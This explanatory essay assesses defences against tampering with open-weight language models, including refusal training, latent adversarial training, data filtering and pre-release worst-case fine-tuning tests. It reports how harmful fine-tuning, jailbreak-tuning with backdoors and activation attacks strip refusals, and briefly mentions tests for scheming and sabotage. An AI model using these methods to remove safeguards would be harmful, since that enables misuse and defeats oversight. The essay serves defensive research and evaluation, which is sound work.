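Like TAR, latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against simulated attacks, but these attacks change the model's internal activity instead of its weights. An algorithm searches for small changes to this activity that would make the model comply with a harmful request, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite them. A related method, ReFAT, repeatedly suppresses the model's internal signal for refusing during training, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on that one signal.

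Another group of defences lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the result useless. The developer prepares the weights so that training the model to give harmful replies also damages its general ability. An attacker might then get a model that agrees to plan a burglary but can no longer write a coherent plan. Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) is a recent example. To succeed, such a defence has to distinguish harmful training from the ordinary fine-tuning that makes open weights useful to a law firm or a hospital.

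### What happened when other teams tested the defences

Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and the knowledge version of TAR, using the developers' released models. They left out the refusal version of TAR because its reported benefit was marginal. They mostly used attacks that the developers said the defences could withstand.

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same code and data, but allowed randomness in each run and ran every attack five times. In some set-ups, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. The developers' figure was accurate, since it fell within the range of the new results, but it came from a single run and results varied widely between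 runs.

TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that another raised the biosecurity score only to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to that of the model without TAR.

The best run matters because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works one time in five, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). They can then keep the copy that worked.

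An average over many attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. If 27 attacks fail and one succeeds, the average still looks excellent. The early version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data.

Qi and colleagues also found that the dangerous knowledge was still in the models. An early TAR model scored no better than chance on biosecurity questions in the test's standard format, but scored more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a different format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless questions about biology. Even that version recovered most of its biosecurity score after fine-tuning on material that did not contain the dangerous knowledge. Similarly, fine-tuning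 on a small set of harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Unrelated training should not have restored the information if either defence had erased it.

Developers and critics have since come closer to agreeing on how long such defences last. According to Qi and colleagues, the early TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In their 2025 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and in the revised paper they thank five of the re-testers for useful discussions. Casper and colleagues report in a survey that the best resistance independent testers have confirmed for any method is around several hundred steps. Casper's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who helped supervise the work on TAR, and Peter Henderson, who helped re-test it.

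*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compared TAR with LAT and representation rerouting by measuring models throughout an attack instead of only at the end. At each check, it multiplied the share of biosecurity questions the model got wrong by the share of general questions it got right, then combined these products over the whole attack. A model scores high only if it stays both safe and capable.

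TAR came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Over the attack, it got only about 8% of the dangerous questions right, but also only about 14% of the general questions. Guessing would have got about a quarter of the dangerous questions right, so the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. LAT scored 0.321, hardly better than the 0.316 of a similar Llama model with no added defence, and representation rerouting scored 0.297. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences this small don't establish much.

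### TamperBench's test of 21 models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, *TAMPERBENCH*, on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence (TAR, LAT, ReFAT, CRL or representation rerouting). For these they used weights published by each defence's developers, so a faulty copy could not explain a poor result.

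They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, for 189 pairs of model and attack. They ran 40 trials for each pair, 7,560 in total, while a search program varied the details of the attack to find the most harmful outcome. This is a much harder test than running each attack once, and closer to what a patient attacker would do.

They then ignored any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its starting score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to stay at or above 40.5%. Without this limit, the search could select models that never refuse but are too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% under one form of retraining.

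To measure harm, the researchers gave each tampered model a set of harmful requests and graded the replies with an automated tool called StrongREJECT. It scores each reply from 0, for a flat refusal, to 1, for a fully specific and convincing answer. A model's score is the average across its replies.

This score averages how fully and specifically the model answers each request, so it is not the percentage of requests answered. A model would score 0.5 if it refused half the requests and answered the other half in full, or if it answered every request rather vaguely. The grader also does not check whether the instructions would work, so a fluent but useless recipe for a poison could score highly. A model with a score of 0.8 is therefore very willing to help but not necessarily very dangerous.

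For each of the 21 models, Hossain and colleagues reported the highest score that any of the nine kinds of tampering produced. All of these scores were above 0.74, and they ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence. Some of these models had weak refusals even before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64.

| Kind of tampering | Effect on harmfulness |
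|---|---|
| Harmless retraining of all weights | Increased, with little loss of capability |
| Harmless retraining of a small set of added weights | Increased, with little loss of capability |
| Harmful retraining of all weights | Average score 0.82 |
| Harmful retraining of a small set of added weights | Average score 0.81 |
| Harmful retraining across languages | Average score 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | Average score 0.84 |
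| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | Average score 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | Average score 0.76 |
| Disturbing internal activity while the model runs | Comparatively mild in models with 7 to 8 billion weights |

Jailbreak-tuning combines harmful retraining with patterns used in jailbreaks. The competing-objectives form produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but the six kinds of harmful retraining had similar results. A defence that stopped only the most effective kind would leave an attacker with several good alternatives.

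Hossain and colleagues also compared models before and after the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and, in many cases, to refuse. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with this training were usually somewhat less harmful after tampering, but in the Llama 3 family they were usually more harmful. Tampered Llama models refused about equally often with or without the training, but those with it gave better answers to harmful requests, so the training can also make a model more useful to an attacker.

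The added defences made little difference. TAR had the clearest effect, lowering Llama-3-8B-Instruct's highest score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. The 10% limit doesn't count this loss, because it is measured from the TAR model's already reduced score. CRL preserved the model's general ability, but its highest score was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence. The other three defences brought no improvement. Stephen Casper helped develop LAT and also co-authored TamperBench, so the finding that LAT failed doesn't come only from rival researchers.

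Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL seriously damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet attackers could still raise these models' average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

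Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two of these defences, Booster and a version of TAR, in case the settings from the original papers did not suit the new models. Against a full-strength attack, the scores were still 0.82 or higher.

Most of the models in TamperBench are small compared with the strongest open-weight ones. Hossain and colleagues tried a few attacks on larger models, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88. These trials suggest that size alone offers no protection, but they don't cover models with hundreds of billions of weights.

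The limit on lost capability also relies on a single test, MMLU-Pro, so it doesn't rule out losses in other abilities. Hossain and colleagues defend this choice by noting that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually fell too. But the models within the limit are those whose MMLU-Pro scores held up, and this comparison doesn't show that their other abilities did. Some of these tampered models may be less useful to an attacker than their MMLU-Pro scores suggest.

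In other respects, TamperBench may overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker with more than 40 attempts could do better. Most of its attacks also involve retraining, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards hardened against retraining can fail even when the attacker does no retraining.

### Casual users and the cost of tampering

Supporters of refusal training can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse may give up after a refusal, and people who use an open-weight model through a product such as a homework app can't switch to a different model.

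This argument is weaker for people who choose their own model, because they don't have to do the tampering themselves. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that thousands of text models had been altered to disable safeguards, and these models are available to download. A person who can install the original model can usually install an altered one as easily.

The figure of thousands is rough because it comes from searches of Hugging Face for labels that advertise the removal of safeguards, and some labels may be wrong or attached to several copies of the same model. It also counts models rather than users, many of whom may be novelists or security researchers tired of unnecessary refusals. Several of the survey's authors work on defences against tampering, and one works for Hugging Face, so they have an interest in how people see the problem, but anyone can repeat the searches. Casper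 and colleagues also mention research that found models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and say that hosting sites can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

Easy copying also weakens the argument that defences raise an attacker's costs. Suppose tampering with a model costs $50, and a new defence raises that to $5,000. If 1,000 people each had to pay $5,000, many would give up. But if one of them pays and shares the modified model, the other 999 pay nothing, and the cost averages $5 per person. Raising the cost helps most when nobody who can afford the tampering is willing to share the result.

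Current defences don't raise the cost nearly that much. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a greater obstacle than paying for computing power, but they think it's unclear how great an obstacle it is.

Defences do seem to help against accidents and weak attacks. After harmless retraining, the CRL model in TamperBench had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with less training and only a small proportion of harmful examples. With settings chosen to resist that attack, Booster reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. A defence like this might help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without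 noticing that a few of them are harmful, but someone trying to remove the safeguards would use a stronger attack.

### What would show that a refusal defence works

Qi and colleagues suggest a comparison with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone might still open the safe, but a buyer knows what the test involved and can decide whether that is enough. A developer could make a similar claim about a model by naming the kinds of tampering it should withstand and the time and money an attacker would need.

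Outside testers would then have to try to disprove the claim. They would need the weights and a full description of the defence, since attackers may learn how it works. They would also need to be free to change prompts and the model's internal activity as well as its weights, retry failed attacks, and report the most harmful result instead of the average.

In TamperBench's terms, a successful defence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct would leave the model's MMLU-Pro score near 45% before any attack. After the strongest attack within the stated budget, the model's harmfulness would stay close to its level before tampering, whereas the undefended model's harmfulness reaches 0.88. The defence would also have to work on a model near the frontier, and withstand attacks with a budget large enough to deter the one capable person who might otherwise break it and share the result.

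## Whether leaving out dangerous knowledge works better than refusal

Data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If a model was never trained on how to make a certain toxin, an attacker can't extract the method by rephrasing the question or removing the model's refusals. They have to teach the model the missing material or supply it along with the question. The model might also work out the method from harmless training data, but Casper and colleagues treat whether this happens in practice as an open question.

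In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training language models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Several large developers had already said that they filtered hazardous text, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

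### Screening the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the team could attribute differences in their knowledge to the filter.

The full screening process had three steps:

1. An existing language model read 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons and listed their key terms.
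2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents very cheaply.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it rated as probably hazardous.

A news story that mentions a pathogen once would pass at step 2. A school lesson on vaccines might contain several listed terms, go to the classifier and be kept. A paper on making a virus spread more easily should be removed.

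O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a final phase with more instructive and specialised text. The weak filter was the same in the main run but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Both removed a lot of harmless biology, because the team preferred that to letting hazardous documents through. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

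### What the filtered models knew

To measure dangerous knowledge safely, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, well above chance, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

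The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, though O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The team then compared filtering with representation rerouting, which they tried with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it had done badly in earlier tests.

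| Test | Filtered models | Rerouted models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | Scored below the unfiltered model | Scored slightly lower still |
| Harder version of the questions | Scored about the same as chance | Scored slightly higher than the filtered models |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Gave away more than rerouted models | Held up better |
| Retraining on harmless text | Gained no dangerous knowledge | Lost their protection quickly |
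| Retraining on weapons-related biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Lost their protection more than ten times sooner |
| A passage containing the answer | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Retraining and a passage together | Answered well | Answered well |

The 10,000 steps covered about 305 million tokens. Among the studies O'Brien and colleagues compared, no other team had tested a defence against so much retraining. Filtering did far better than the defences that attackers had undone within several hundred steps. Models with both filtering and rerouting did best overall, but even they failed the last test in the table.

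The team took its list of blocked terms from the same collection of documents it later used for the retraining attack, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. A developer would have to guess which documents an attacker might use. The UK AI Security Institute helped run the experiment, so its high rating of careful data selection isn't independent support for the result.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

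Unlearning, which is done after the main training run, makes dangerous knowledge harder to find but leaves it in the model, so someone with the right method can still retrieve it. Filtering keeps that knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data.

However, the weights a model uses to answer a question about a pathogen also help it answer questions about vaccines, cells and laboratory work. Unlearning has to make the pathogen answers worse without harming the others, and the easiest way for training to do that is to change how the model uses its knowledge rather than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training on a related task can then bring those abilities back.

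The harmless retraining in the table supports this explanation, as did similar results for RepNoise and TAR. Retraining on text unrelated to biology restored the rerouted models' knowledge but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

Rathi and Radford (2026) found a similar difference in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models were ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as models treated with one of the best unlearning methods.

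Suppression can also begin during the main training run. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. This is a much larger gain than anyone has confirmed for unlearning after training, but the model was small and medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons.

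Teaching a model false information has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores. The team suspects the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

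### A challenge to the result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of the resistance came from filtering. They agree that complete filtering keeps the removed documents out of the weights. But how quickly a model can learn those documents later also depends on what else it has learned and the exact form of its weights. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still respond very differently to further training.

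They retested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They first made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same. When retrained, it learned about as well as the unfiltered model, scoring 69.3% on the questions used in the retraining, compared with the unfiltered model's 68.9%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

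That conclusion is stronger than their results support. On questions the models had not seen during retraining, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so part of the gap may have remained. Each figure is an average of only three runs, each lasting 293 steps rather than 10,000. Even so, an attacker can choose the form of the weights before starting, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test against that. They say that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

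### Supplying the missing material

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

The team replies that a person who can search for a paper doesn't need the model to find it. This is fair, but a novice may need help understanding the paper, and the experiment provides little evidence about that. The researchers chose questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the results show that the filtered models could look up an answer, not that they could guide someone through a difficult laboratory method.

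The same weakness means that filtering hinders legitimate users less. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model can give it the relevant virology papers. A provider that hosts the model can restrict a library of sensitive papers to vetted users, but nobody can restrict who supplies such papers to an open-weight model.

Retraining is the more lasting way to restore the missing knowledge. The attack that retrained the model on 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much.

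Suitable training data might be hard to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they contain fairly harmless material. Dangerous data might cost more and require rare expertise. That could stop an angry student, but a government weapons programme has both money and experts, and its retrained model could leak.

The same problem affects specialised biological models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so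 it's unclear how much the filter had weakened those abilities.

### Filtering much larger models

Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens in many languages, and hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Radford had seen how little text a model needs to learn something when he worked on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered across English web pages. A filter that judges whole documents must either keep a page with two dangerous sentences or discard the whole page.

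Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and hid medical words and phrases while keeping the text around them. An unfiltered model could match their largest model at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

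The figure of 7,000 measures how much the filter slowed the original learning, not how much more effort an attacker would need to restore medical knowledge by fine-tuning.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because one might expect a larger model to learn more from the few passages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford also found that an inaccurate filter could still work well if they set it to remove more text and trained for long enough. But their largest model was tiny by current standards. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class (parameters are, in effect, weights), making it more than 1,600 times as large.

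Mistakes also cost more to fix at that size. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and might then have to start again. They also report that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering worked in one model and failed in another.

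### Biology, hacking and bad behaviour

Filtering seems to work best on precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as much of the biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can write French, repair spreadsheets and explain photosynthesis without knowing which changes help a particular virus to spread. Even with this kind of knowledge, the filtered topic can be too narrow. Casper and colleagues report that filtering entire scientific fields has had lasting effects, but filtering more specialised topics has not.

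Hacking knowledge is harder to isolate. If a bank asks a model to check its login page, the model has to read the code, find a flaw and show that the flaw matters before it can suggest a repair. Someone trying to steal the bank's customer records needs the same help, except for the repair. A developer can remove hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that is good at programming and can keep testing its ideas may rediscover much of what they contain. It can also run its code and learn from the result, which is much easier than running a biology experiment.

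Filtering works poorly against harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing a cruel message to a classmate. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies, even after safety training. Refusal training is still useful for these cases, and it can work together with filtering. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

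### Models released with weaker hacking skills

In late 2026 several Chinese companies tried filtering on large commercial models, and they chose hacking, the harder subject. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and from the data for mid-training, a phase between the main training run and the final polishing. If the main training data covered software flaws, this filtering would not have removed what the model learned from it.

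In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability without reversing it. When The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reported the results, nobody outside the company had verified them.

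Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. It trained the model on finding and fixing software flaws but left out material on developing attacks, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* in The Straits Times. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave users more help with breaking into software. According to the same article, the company promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

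Tencent says Hy4 has substantial biological knowledge but is worse than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*. This limits what the model can do with its knowledge, but further training or a better model might overcome that limit.

Alibaba followed on 16 November with Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The company removed data meant to improve attacks and kept data on detecting, checking and repairing flaws. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026) reports that Alibaba's own experts judged the model substantially better at defence and significantly safer against offensive use. Alibaba also reported a better score for writing secure code, but a model that writes secure code can still be good at attacking other people's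 code. Outsiders had not verified these results either, according to La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad*.

Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed but plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models with open weights, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. The option of filtering out dangerous knowledge hasn't led Alibaba to release its strongest model openly, although the company may also have commercial reasons for keeping it closed.

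All three companies had another reason to advertise their models' weak hacking skills. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's commerce ministry proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect".

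Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers, which would contain few examples of hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, Moonshot filtered the training data by accident. But American officials' claims about copying are still allegations, and K3's low score doesn't show how quickly someone could teach it the missing skills.

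### A test at frontier scale

To settle whether filtering works for the strongest open-weight models, a developer would need to train two versions of such a model, identical except that one's training data is filtered. Outside testers would get both sets of weights before release. They would retrain the filtered version with budgets ranging from a hobbyist's to a large criminal group's, try different forms of its weights, and give it search tools and documents. They would also measure whether it could help people through long, realistic tasks, using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, because multiple-choice questions mostly test recall.

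For biology, filtering would succeed if the retrained model still performed well below the unfiltered one until the attacker had spent nearly as much as the expertise would cost elsewhere. It would fail if a few days of training on published papers closed the gap. For hacking, the filtered model would have to lose most of its ability to attack systems, not regain it after retraining, and remain about as good at programming and fixing flaws. A drop from 90.5% to 81.0% before any tampering falls far short of that standard.

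Two full training runs at this scale would be very expensive, but a developer could train pairs of smaller models at several sizes and see whether restoring the knowledge gets harder or easier as the models grow. Moonshot may not need to train new models, since it has already compared K3.1 Pro with a similar unfiltered version. It could give both to outside testers, who could try to teach the filtered model the missing knowledge.

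## What external testing before release can establish

If Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro to outside testers, they could ask it for help with a cyberattack and count how often it refused, which would show how the model behaves as released. Or they could remove its refusals, give it tools and further training, and find out how much help it can give.

A school that runs a homework app on an open-weight model needs to know whether the model refuses harmful requests, because its pupils can't alter the weights. But a developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

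Two models might both refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, even if one has almost no information on the subject and the other could guide a beginner through the work. They would get the same score on a refusal test, but publishing the second would be far more dangerous.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this worst-case test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which ignores how an attacker can modify the model.

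They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They worked on a nearly finished version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. They wanted to know whether a tampered gpt-oss could reach the framework's High level in the other two areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

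The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and remained about as capable as before. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking exercises.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts.

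This is how the retrained gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
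| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Higher by more than chance would explain |

The written questions show why refusal tests are not enough. Human experts score about 20% on them. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts. On ProtocolQA, where strong experts score 54%, the retrained version scored below them even after training aimed at that skill.

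SecureBio, a non-profit group that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

The hacking results were weaker. The staff trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. The staff also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps. Without hints, no model completed any of them.

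Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would probably be noticed making them against a live bank.

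Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not significantly advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level that the released gpt-oss reached without browsing. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but the company also considered threat scenarios and available safeguards.

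The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious training. The absolute results could understate the danger, because OpenAI used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and didn't try teaching the model the biology documents it had filtered out. A patient attacker might improve on all three, though few attackers have OpenAI's training methods.

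### What METR reviewed

OpenAI designed and ran most of this test itself, so it asked outsiders to criticise the method. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The early results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that the staff had used to try out the method. METR then questioned OpenAI's researchers and made its recommendations before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

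OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and would either draw out more dangerous ability or improve the set of tests. It also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. A mistake on ProtocolQA could therefore have affected whether OpenAI rated a model as High.

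An early version of ProtocolQA had such a mistake and overestimated how well models did. OpenAI corrected it and tested every model again. It also added training data in which another model had put errors into biological procedures, to train gpt-oss to find them. METR had asked for training closer to ProtocolQA. Without it, a low score might only have meant that OpenAI's staff hadn't tried hard enough. OpenAI also stated its assumptions about the attacker, showed results for a version trained only to stop refusing, and published a chart of how the model's results changed with more computing power per question.

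OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's ability but only two of six for additional tests.

The main remaining disagreement was about the meaning of High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better, but couldn't check what result would have stopped the release.

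METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also left out some plausible cases. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the retrained model, which someone else could then modify further.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says that it did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The edit was small, but the removed passage concerned OpenAI's response on thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

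### Four outside testers for Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab gave outsiders the model itself. Before it released Inkling in July 2026, four organisations had early access, each with its own assignment:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse, checking the model against the lab's rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
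- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape control, such as scheming, sabotage and awareness that it was being tested.

This covers much more than OpenAI's worst-case test did. A model like Inkling can fail a person in distress who uses it through an ordinary app, even if that person has no interest in tampering with it and the model contains no information about viruses.

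Thinking Machines Lab also ran its own tests, including harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, in 17 languages and using text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. The lab decided to publish Inkling based on these results, the outside tests and its worst-case fine-tuning test.

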